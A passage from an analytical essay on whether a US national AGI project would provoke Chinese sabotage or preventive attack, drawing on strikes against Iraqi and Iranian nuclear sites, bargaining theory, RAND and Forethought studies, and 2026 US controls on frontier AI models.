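| Pentagon | July 2, 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
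| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | One year to build a weapon, up from nine months before the strikes |

People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* distinguishes the time Iran needs to rebuild its program from the time it needs to get a weapon. A country could take years to restore its enrichment plants and still build a bomb sooner from uranium it had already enriched.

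Even summaries of the same intelligence differ. The bombing added three months to the time Iran would need, according to the figures that Slattery and colleagues report. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026), which cites the same Reuters reporting, describes a setback of up to about a year.

Both figures estimate how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it tried, not when it would have one. Almost 11 months after the bombing, American intelligence still put that time at a year, which suggests that Iran had made little progress. The reason may be damage to its plants or fear of another attack. If it is fear, the strikes have delayed a bomb for longer than the estimates suggest, but the delay will last only as long as the attackers can credibly threaten to strike again.

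The war that began in February 2026 included more strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but these apparently caused little further delay to its nuclear program. Most of the American and Israeli attacks targeted Iran's conventional forces. According to Israel Hayom, significantly damaging the nuclear program would require destroying or removing the enriched uranium, which the IAEA thinks could be enough for up to ten bombs.

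The bombing also made Iran harder to monitor. Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. In a November 2026 report, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has not let the agency inspect, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

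A rival that bombed an American AI project could have the same trouble. The United States would probably expel suspected spies, stop publishing information about its data centers, and move the work somewhere less conspicuous. The attack would delay the project by some months, but the rival would then find it harder to tell when it needed to attack again.

### What survives the loss of a building

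A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can be copied, unlike the hard-to-make material that a nuclear program depends on. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government could keep copies in several vaults, and an attacker would not know whether it had destroyed them all.

Researchers would also still know which methods had worked and which had failed, so they could repeat a lost training run faster than the first time. Iran has a similar advantage. Grossi based his short estimate partly on the industrial and technological capacity that survived the bombing.

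The attack could still hurt the project badly, because a model is of limited use without chips to run it on. Suppose a project has enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers at once and loses 90 percent of those chips. It can still run 10,000 researchers, each as capable as before, but together they will do much less work. If the danger comes from huge numbers of AIs improving their successors, destroying data centers would slow that process even if every copy of the weights survived.

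An attack during construction could delay the project by up to two years. After training had finished, the same attack would leave the United States with a working model but too few chips, a shortage it could ease by taking over commercial data centers. A rival would therefore gain most by attacking early, when it would have the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

The United States is also much richer than the countries attacked in the nuclear cases. Iraq and Iran were far weaker than their attackers, and both had trouble replacing specialized equipment. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. The United States could rebuild on a scale that neither country could approach, and it could retaliate against Chinese data centers while rebuilding. China would have to keep attacking a nuclear power to prevent the project from recovering.

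Replacement hardware would also be better than the original. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips improve 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site rebuilt after two years with the same power supply would have about two and a half times the computing power of the one destroyed.

Algorithms would also keep improving, since researchers can test many ideas on small clusters of chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect that threats of attack could temporarily slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result each year, while chips improve at the rate Scher and Thiergart estimate. A training run that needs 1,000 megawatts today would need about 310 next year and about 100 the year after. In four years it would need about 10, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. By then, attacks on the largest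 data centers might still keep a project from building the newest models, but they could no longer stop it from regaining the level it had reached before the first attack.

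## Would a rival choose attack over racing, stealing or bargaining?

China could fear an American AGI project, find it, have the means to delay it, and still decide not to attack. It could spend more on its own AI, steal American model weights, or offer concessions in return for limits on the project. Attacking makes sense only if Chinese leaders expect all of these options to leave them worse off than an attack would.

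### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments can usually find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. If both sides agree that one state has a three in four chance of winning a war over territory, giving it three quarters of the territory would spare them both the losses of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asked what stops rational leaders from reaching them.

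Fearon found essentially two reasons why states might fight rather than bargain. Leaders may bluff about their strength or resolve to get better terms, and so misjudge one another. Or they may understand one another perfectly but be unable to trust the other side to keep its word, because no court or police force can enforce an agreement between them. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can lead to preventive war because a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later.

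An American president could promise to share the benefits of AGI and leave the Communist Party in power. If AGI then made the United States overwhelmingly strong, the next president could break the promise with few consequences. So Chinese leaders might attack even if they believed the first president was sincere.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to one cause, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. It concludes that misjudgment and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state succeeds in building superintelligence.

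### A worked example

Suppose two states share a stream of income worth 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. One state is rising and the other is declining. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream for good, and the war costs each side *c*.

The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war now, so war now is worth 10*p* − *c* to it. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's whole income, 1. By next year the declining state's chance of winning will have dropped to *q*. The rising state will then offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, 10*q* − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10*q* − *c*).

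| Chance of winning now (*p*) | Chance next year (*q*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of war now | Value of waiting, at most | What the declining state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 1 | 3 | 1 | Attacks |
| 40% | 35% | 1 | 3 | 3.25 | Accepts a large enough offer |
| 40% | 5% | 4 | 0 | 1 | Doesn't attack |

The war in the top row leaves the declining state with 3 and the rising state with 5. Both would do better with a permanent 40–60 split of the income, which would give them 4 and 6. The declining state rejects that split because it knows the payments would stop next year. With a war cost of 1, it attacks whenever it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 32 percent.

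The bottom row crudely represents nuclear weapons. If retaliation raises the cost of war to 4, war is worth nothing to the declining state, so any offer is better, however weak the state expects to become. A real nuclear war could do far more damage than that.

A slower decline also makes peace easier to keep. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 40 percent to 5 percent, but takes four years to do so, passing through 33, 25 and 16 percent. The rising state can now keep the peace even if war costs only 1. It has to hand over 93 percent of the income in the first year, 95 percent in the second, 96 percent in the third, 60 percent in the fourth and nothing after that.

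A slower rise makes a deal possible, but on terms that few governments would accept. An American president would struggle to persuade Congress to give China most of the early gains from AI, even if the deal removed the risk of war.

Powell adds another reason to fight, which doesn't require any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, so a state may prefer to fight once and remove the threat. In the example, spending 0.2 a year on arms forever costs 2 in total, twice the cost of the cheaper war. An endless race to build data centers could give both governments the same reason to fight.

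### What the example leaves out

The declining state in the example can choose only between peace and total war, but China could also corrupt a training run and hope that nobody noticed. Nuclear weapons deter this much less, because a hidden cyberattack is unlikely to start a nuclear war. If China would gain 1 unit from successful sabotage and lose 100 in a nuclear war, sabotage would benefit it on average as long as the chance of escalation stayed below about 1 percent.

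Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China with sabotage as an option. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies grow more if the two countries cooperate than if they sabotage each other, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. The incentives get worse when Root adds decisive "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Adding risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, may make cooperation possible.

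Root starts by assuming that sabotage benefits the saboteur whatever the other side does. That may be false for a well-guarded project that can restore a saved copy of its model and lose only a few weeks.

The example also assumes that war settles the contest permanently, but the attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites at best delayed those countries' nuclear programs. If China could gain only a year by attacking, it would soon face the same choice again.

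Finally, the calculation assumes that the declining state has no way to catch up. Suppose instead that it can try to steal the technology behind its rival's rise. Its chance of winning next year is 35 percent if the theft works and 5 percent if it fails. With a war cost of 1, the declining state prefers theft to war only if the theft is at least 89 percent likely to work. With a war cost of 2.5, a 56 percent chance is enough. So a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to try theft first, even when it isn't confident of success. Perfect security around the model weights would remove that option.

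### RAND's study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI would tempt states into preventive war. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from getting one.

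RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the four variables it uses:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, counting excessive demands by a stronger rival as a form of conflict.

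The worked example roughly represents the shift in power, the effectiveness of force and its cost. But it treats future conflict as certain, since the rising state always exploits its strength. Suppose instead that the rising state might keep paying 40 percent of the income forever. If the declining state thought this at least 56 percent likely, a large enough payment this year could still prevent the war in the top row of the table. Chinese leaders could therefore wait without trusting the United States completely.

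According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Clark concludes that the danger depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. A country that is behind can hope to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, but it may think it has no time to catch up if AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

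The finding about monopolies makes sense because the state that is behind is less likely to win a war, even though it has more to fear. Suppose a state with AGI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now and expects only a 50 percent chance once its rival has AGI too. Even if the damage from war is 4, the level that kept the weaker state peaceful in the table, attacking is worth 5 and waiting at most 1.9. The damage has to reach 8 before the stronger state holds back.

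A successful American project could give Washington both the means and a motive to attack Chinese laboratories. Stokes's advice in the CNAS report might lead Chinese planners to expect such an attack, which would give them a further reason to act before the American project was finished.

Burdette and Demelash first wrote that "preventive war" was more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. In the later RAND version, the claim is about "preventive attacks", which covers more cases because an attack can be a single strike that never becomes a war. Both versions describe the probability of war as low.

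*Superintelligence Strategy* is much more pessimistic than the RAND study and treats extreme escalation as the typical outcome. The two works are closer once sabotage is separated from war, since China could quietly damage many training runs while war remained unlikely. But they still disagree about escalation, and they emphasize different attackers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the lagging state attacks to prevent a monopoly, which the RAND study considers the less likely case.

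Neither work assigns a probability to war. "Low in absolute terms" could mean one percent or ten percent, and the difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to start a national project.

### What would hold China back

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania research center Perry World House, contains differing views on how dangerous the race is. Contributor James Fearon, who described the commitment problem 30 years earlier, doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify an attack.

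Fearon argues that because of nuclear weapons, a country's ability to survive no longer depends on its size. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

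In the worked example's terms, nuclear weapons raise the cost of war and limit how far China's position can fall, even if AGI makes the United States much richer and better armed.

Fearon also points out that a rival could repair its nuclear deterrent rather than attack, race or steal. Worried about American missile defenses, Russia developed new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could move missile submarines to an inland lake. It could even hide small nuclear devices inside the United States. Fearon acknowledges that such measures would be dangerous, but China could take many of them without attacking anyone.

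His argument covers only the fear of American domination. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by pursuing their own aims.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know little about their rivals' abilities, intentions and limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore argues that a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. She also hopes AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would react to a threat or a blockade.

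Her advice fits Fearon's account of war through misjudgment, but it fits badly with the commitment problem, in which states that understand one another perfectly still fight because power is shifting quickly. If that is the main danger, a faster race makes it worse, and openness would only confirm to China that it was about to lose.

Kreps assumes that governments can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He expects competition at that pace to set off international crises and to make companies and governments cut corners on safety.

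Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that AI might give leaders a reason to consider force, but deterrence would also have to fail before they attacked. He notes that hostility between states is common but rarely leads to war. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

He also suggests that China may not want to stop the American effort. It could be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then using the results more effectively than the United States does. That strategy would make espionage a priority, and an attack could be counterproductive because it would damage the laboratories China hoped to learn from.

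Mueller worries more about small attacks than large ones. Crippling the American AI industry by physical force would take many strikes, and China could not hide them or rule out a nuclear response. A covert attack is harder to deter because the attacker expects to escape blame. Threatening to retaliate against Chinese AI may not help either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry if its opponent lost more. But the covert attacks that are easiest to hide also tend to do the least damage.

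A rival might still attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders could feel much the same if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race.

### Racing and bargaining

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries would race. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, as the technology spreads. Both countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

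The model doesn't include attack as an option, but *B* helps explain why a country might not choose it. A runner-up that can buy, copy or imitate AGI may do well enough to accept second place. A country that plans to be a fast follower is betting that *B* will be large, whereas the argument for preventive attack depends on the assumption that the runner-up loses nearly everything.

Bargaining could give China a more reliable share, but each side would first have to judge correctly what the other would fight over. Fearon describes how Russia misjudged Japan before their war in 1904. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The tsar and his advisers refused to make real concessions because they thought Japan, the weaker power, would not dare to attack. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at about fifty-fifty if Japan attacked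 immediately, and the government chose war.

Japanese leaders had better intelligence than the Russians and knew their army was stronger than it looked. They could not prove its strength without revealing how they planned to fight. China would have the same difficulty if its best means of attack were hidden access to American computer networks. Revealing that access would make a threat believable, but the United States would then cut it off.

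The CNAS report notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could clear up a false alarm or convey a warning, but it could not bind a future American president who had superintelligence to a promise.

### How rivals responded to the first nuclear programs

The Soviet Union responded to the real Manhattan Project by stealing from it and building its own bomb. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on designs during the war. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small research effort into a crash program under Lavrentiy Beria. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb.

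The Soviet Union did not attack Los Alamos, but it had little opportunity. It was fighting Germany alongside the United States until May 1945, and it had no bombers that could carry out an effective raid on New Mexico. So the case is weak evidence of what Stalin would have done if he could have stopped the project. Unlike the Soviet Union then, China today has long-range missiles and skilled hackers.

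The Soviet Union fared well during the four-year American nuclear monopoly. The United States could not push it out of Eastern Europe or deter it from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Stalin's decision to race and steal proved sound, partly because the United States had only about a dozen bombs as late as 1947. An AI system that could design its own successors might extend a country's lead much faster than American factories could build bombs in the 1940s.

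The United States also considered using force to keep its monopoly on atomic weapons. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that if any country that was not a firm ally began to make them, the United States should destroy that country's capacity to do so. Several senior military figures favored a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman publicly rejected the idea in 1950.

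The United States had practical reasons for restraint. Its small stockpile might not have won the war, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. American intelligence was also poor. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, nearly four years after the test took place. Still, the United States had a monopoly, saw a hostile rival trying to end it, and did not attack, which is awkward for the view that monopolists are the most likely attackers.

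China's nuclear program was an easier target for the United States. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the American debate from 1961 to 1964 over how to stop it. President Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China, and his officials studied air strikes, covert sabotage and joint action with Moscow. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest.

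The following year a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, even though China could not have retaliated against the American mainland. China tested its first bomb a month later.

American officials had decided that the threat was tolerable. They expected China to become bolder in Asia, but they did not think the United States would stop being an independent power. A Chinese government that expected American superintelligence to end China's own independence would weigh an attack differently. Still, the episode shows that a government can start out alarmed, study an attack for years and conclude that the danger is smaller than it first seemed.

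### Who attacks nuclear programs

A few famous cases can mislead, so *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) uses data on every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. The paper examines why states target some nuclear programs and leave others alone.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to carry out these attacks when they believed that the country building the weapons might use them or behave aggressively in other ways. If the threat seemed great enough, states were willing to accept serious consequences. These findings are evidence against the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation prevents such attacks.

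This supports part of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If the same pattern held for AI, China's decision would depend less on the penalties for attacking than on what it expected the United States to do with AGI. A project whose leaders described it as a route to permanent dominance would be more likely to provoke an attack than an equally capable one built by a country that China did not fear.

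However, the programs in the study belonged to countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was mostly conventional. Attacking an American AGI project would risk nuclear retaliation from one of the world's two largest nuclear powers, and the finding can't show that China would ignore that risk.

The data also combine attacks with serious plans to attack. This is reasonable for studying motives, since a government may want to strike but lack the means. But it makes the results better at describing who becomes a target of such planning than at predicting bombing. For example, the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the border conflict of 1969, and the United States drew up plans to bomb a North Korean reactor in 1994, but neither carried out the attack.

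Many of the strikes that did happen were part of wars already under way, so the attackers did not have to risk starting one. The Allies raided a heavy water plant in occupied Norway to hinder the German nuclear program, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor during the 1980s, and the United States hit Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Osirak is the best-known exception. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, data centers might become targets even if neither side was thinking about AGI.

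These cases cannot supply a base rate for attacks on AGI projects, because no nuclear power has watched a stronger one approach a technology that would truly make it all-powerful. The nearest precedent may be the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan announced in 1983. Soviet leaders worried that it could cancel their deterrent and enable an American first strike. They protested, sought limits through arms control and planned cheap countermeasures, but they did not attack the laboratories, partly because many of their scientists concluded that the shield would not work. Chinese scientists might not be able to give their leaders the same assurance about superintelligence.

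## Does a government project provoke more than competing companies do?

A company that built a superintelligence capable of disarming China would frighten Beijing too. The case against consolidation therefore requires evidence that a government project would be more likely to draw an attack than the companies it replaced. Delaney's first two estimates, which don't assume a national project, imply a 42 percent chance of a damaging Chinese response. If a national project raised both estimates by five percentage points, that chance would rise by seven points to 49 percent, which would be a weak objection to the project. If it raised both by 20 points, the chance would rise by 30 points to 72 percent, which would be a serious objection.

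Barnett and Scher compare the two most directly, rating the risk of war as high under a US national project and medium in a "light-touch" world, where private companies lead and the government intervenes little. They argue that light-touch development looks like business as usual and sends no overt signal that the United States intends to disempower China.

These ratings are the judgments of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, who favor a worldwide halt and consider both paths too dangerous. They define the national project as an attempt to gain unilateral control over global AI development, so their high rating partly reflects that aim. A government program with a more modest aim might deserve a lower rating. They also accept that private development could lead to the same outcome if the United States used a company's AI to gain a decisive advantage and force agreements on other countries.

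### A declared aim

A government that announces a race to superintelligence tells its rivals what it wants. Chinese officials can discount the same words from a chief executive, since executives exaggerate to attract investors and don't command armies. A president would also have to ask Congress for the money, and supporters would probably win that vote by talking about China. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, which would be roughly $150 billion a year today.

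But American companies already say they want to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government Manhattan Project would end in extreme escalation, but they also write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are under way, financed by many of the world's most powerful corporations. They expect a rival to disable any project it considers an unacceptable risk, and that could be a company's project as easily as a government's.

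The US government has also declared that it wants AI dominance, without starting a national project. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises a cybersecurity effort that enhances "our global AI dominance". Dominance in such an order could mean market share. A project with a budget, a deadline and a military commander would be harder to interpret as commercial, so it would still add to the provocation, though less than if the government had not declared this aim.

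### The commercial explanation

The biggest disadvantage of a closed government compound may be that the government could not say it exists to serve paying customers, as a company can say of its data center.

Having customers does little to show that a company's data center is harmless, but a data center without any looks much more suspicious. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese analysts think that one in five giant American data centers is doing dangerous work, and that 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 98 percent of the harmless ones serve customers. If they learn that a data center has customers, their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 20 percent to 19. If they learn that it has none, the estimate rises to 56 percent.

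Commercial customers are weak evidence that a data center is harmless, because the same chips can serve them one week and train a new model the next. This is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, which would let rivals tell a destabilizing project from a data center that only runs consumer services. An identifiable government compound might even make commercial sites safer from attack, because China would no longer have to guess which of them housed the dangerous work.

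Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers suggest that private ownership offers limited protection once a war has begun. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an Iranian news agency then published the Revolutionary Guards' list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

On April 3 a Revolutionary Guards general released a video that showed satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and threatened to attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He was treating the campus as a valuable American asset to hit in retaliation, not trying to stop AGI. A government that was at peace and wanted only to stop AGI might still treat a company's data center differently from a military one.

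### Pooled chips and a longer lead

Suppose three companies each own a third of the country's frontier AI chips. A government project that merged them would have three times as many chips as any one of them had. The largest AI sites have been doubling in size about every seven months, and at that rate a single company would need about 11 months to triple its supply. On this crude measure, a merger could stretch a six-month American lead over China to 17 months. A longer lead brings the United States closer to a decisive advantage, and China may see less hope of catching up.

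The real gain would probably be smaller. Many of those chips are busy serving customers, and the project would lose revenue if it diverted them. According to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research nonprofit Forethought, more bureaucracy and less innovation could offset some of the benefit of pooling. China could also pool its chips. If it merged its laboratories as efficiently as the United States did, the U.S. lead might not change, and if it merged them faster, the lead could shrink.

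A faster project would also give China less time to attack. Suppose companies need five years to reach superintelligence and face a 5 percent chance of a serious attack each year. Their total chance of being attacked is about 23 percent. If a national project needs only three years but faces an 8 percent chance each year, its total is about 22 percent. So a project could be more provocative each year and still be no more likely to suffer an attack before it finished. But this benefit disappears if merging the companies takes a couple of years.

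### Targets in one place

Competing companies give the United States a backup if the leader is sabotaged, and a merger would remove it. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the second, and Chinese hackers set the leader back nine months. The second company takes the lead, and the United States falls back only three months. The same setback to a merged project would set the country back all nine months. China therefore has more to gain from sabotaging a merged project than from sabotaging one of several companies.

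To gain nine months against the companies, China would have to damage both leaders and anyone else close behind them. If it had an independent 50 percent chance of damaging each leader, it would have a 25 percent chance of damaging both. A merged project would be a less attractive target only if better security cut China's chance of success below 25 percent. But the companies' defenses aren't really independent, because they rent from the same cloud providers and buy the same chips. One flaw could expose both, so the second company is a less reliable backup than this calculation suggests.

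A merger also doesn't require moving any chips. The government could use the sites the companies have already built, several of which draw close to a gigawatt each. The number of physical targets would then stay the same, although they would all belong to one project.

Better security is one of the main attractions of a merger, because fewer projects mean fewer security systems that could fail. But Forethought points out that more staff and buildings also give attackers more ways in. A single project that grew much larger than the companies combined could be easier to penetrate than they were.

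### How China might respond to a merger

Forethought discusses several ways in which China might respond if the West merged its AGI projects:

- It might merge its own projects.
- It might speed up its development of AGI.
- It might try harder to steal American model weights.
- It might make more serious attacks on the project's security, and make them earlier.
- It might try to slow American progress by other means, such as a blockade of Taiwan.

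Most of these are ways of racing or stealing. Forethought mentions the more serious attacks while discussing how to keep model weights safe, so it seems to mean break-ins rather than missile strikes. Earlier attempts would still matter, because the project would have less time to put its defenses in place. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that China would want them more, and it is unsure which effect would be larger.

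Only the blockade would involve open military force. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a blockade would deprive both private companies and a government project of new chips. It would work slowly, because chips already installed in American data centers would keep running. It would also risk a war with the United States and cut off a large part of the world's electronics supply. China would have to fear the project a great deal to choose a blockade over a cyberattack.

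None of this comes from measurements. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and lists whether a single project would provoke more serious attacks as an open question. Its best guess, which doesn't cover the blockade or the more serious attacks, is that centralization would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal model weights. The note therefore better supports the claim that a merger would intensify the race than the claim that it would provoke an attack.

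### American control over AI companies in 2026

The comparison so far has treated companies as independent of the government. Forethought warns against assuming that government involvement must mean a single project, since a government can also work with companies through contracts and partnerships. Over the course of 2026, the US government moved toward this kind of involvement.

The US government was already a customer of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Patell and Guest cite defense awards to these companies with a ceiling of $200 million. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. An executive order followed on June 2, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model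 for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with the government. The order says that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing.

Three days later, President Trump told reporters he was open to going further and thought it might be time for partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Even a small government stake would make it harder to persuade China that these were ordinary private businesses.

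On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export control powers. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the company needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown called this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company believed that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

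The government first let Anthropic supply some trusted partners, then lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the intervening two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a similar process without a formal order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the company limited the model to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. The government cleared a broad release in July. In August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it.

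Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, repeated the charge of de facto licensing in an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner works for a liberal think tank and is a critic of the president, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had published a similar judgment in June, before the Commerce Department lifted its controls (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

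This is still far from a national AGI project. The government controlled who could use certain finished models and when, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it told Anthropic or OpenAI what to train, moved their researchers or took their chips.

### When companies stop looking private

Chinese officials might ask whether an American AI company can refuse its government, and whether its technology reaches the armed forces.

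Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, which suggests it could not refuse. But it objected in public. The Center for American Progress also describes a long legal fight between the company and the Defense Department, which had moved to label it a "supply chain risk". Chinese analysts could take that dispute as good evidence that the company is independent, since governments rarely fight their own weapons programs in court.

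The military connection is clearer. Besides the defense awards, OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Washington increased its oversight amid concern that military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude from this concern that commercial models could also help the American military.

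Patell and Guest quote a 2025 work by Xiao, who found that after AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to "broader U.S. state power". They made this link even though DeepMind is based in London. If these researchers saw a British laboratory's game-playing program as American state power, a merger of American laboratories might not change their view much. However, they don't make Chinese policy, and they could have seen AlphaGo as a sign of American strength without seeing a threat to China's survival.

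Americans see Chinese companies in much the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on at least seven Chinese AI developers, says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* gives this suspicion some support. Of the 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military that it examined, close to three-quarters reported no state ownership, so a company's private status is evidently a poor guide to whether it works for the armed forces.

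A rival can see a company as an extension of the state and still leave it alone. China has bought hundreds of airliners from Boeing, which also builds fighters for the US Air Force. China's view would probably change if it saw evidence that the US government had started to decide what the most capable models were used for, especially if the government kept the best ones for the military. A formal national project would provide that evidence in a single announcement, while a series of contracts, release orders and ownership stakes could provide it gradually, and China might find no particular moment to object.

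So the extra provocation from a national project depends on when the government announces it. In 2024, an announcement would have ended a fairly hands-off policy. At the end of 2026, it would be one more step toward government involvement, although still a large one. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved anyway as AI begins to affect national security. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a national project is a group of companies under growing state control, and the two differ less than critics of consolidation usually assume.

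### Whether one project is easier to bargain with

A government project could arguably make an attack less likely. Private companies cannot sign a treaty with China, but a government in charge of its country's only AGI project can offer to slow down, order the project's staff to do so, and be held responsible if they don't.

Barnett and Scher, who are critical of a national project, acknowledge that having fewer developers to coordinate might make it simpler to slow or halt American AI development. If the project's leaders concluded that their strategy was too dangerous, they could have their staff design the technology needed to enforce a halt.

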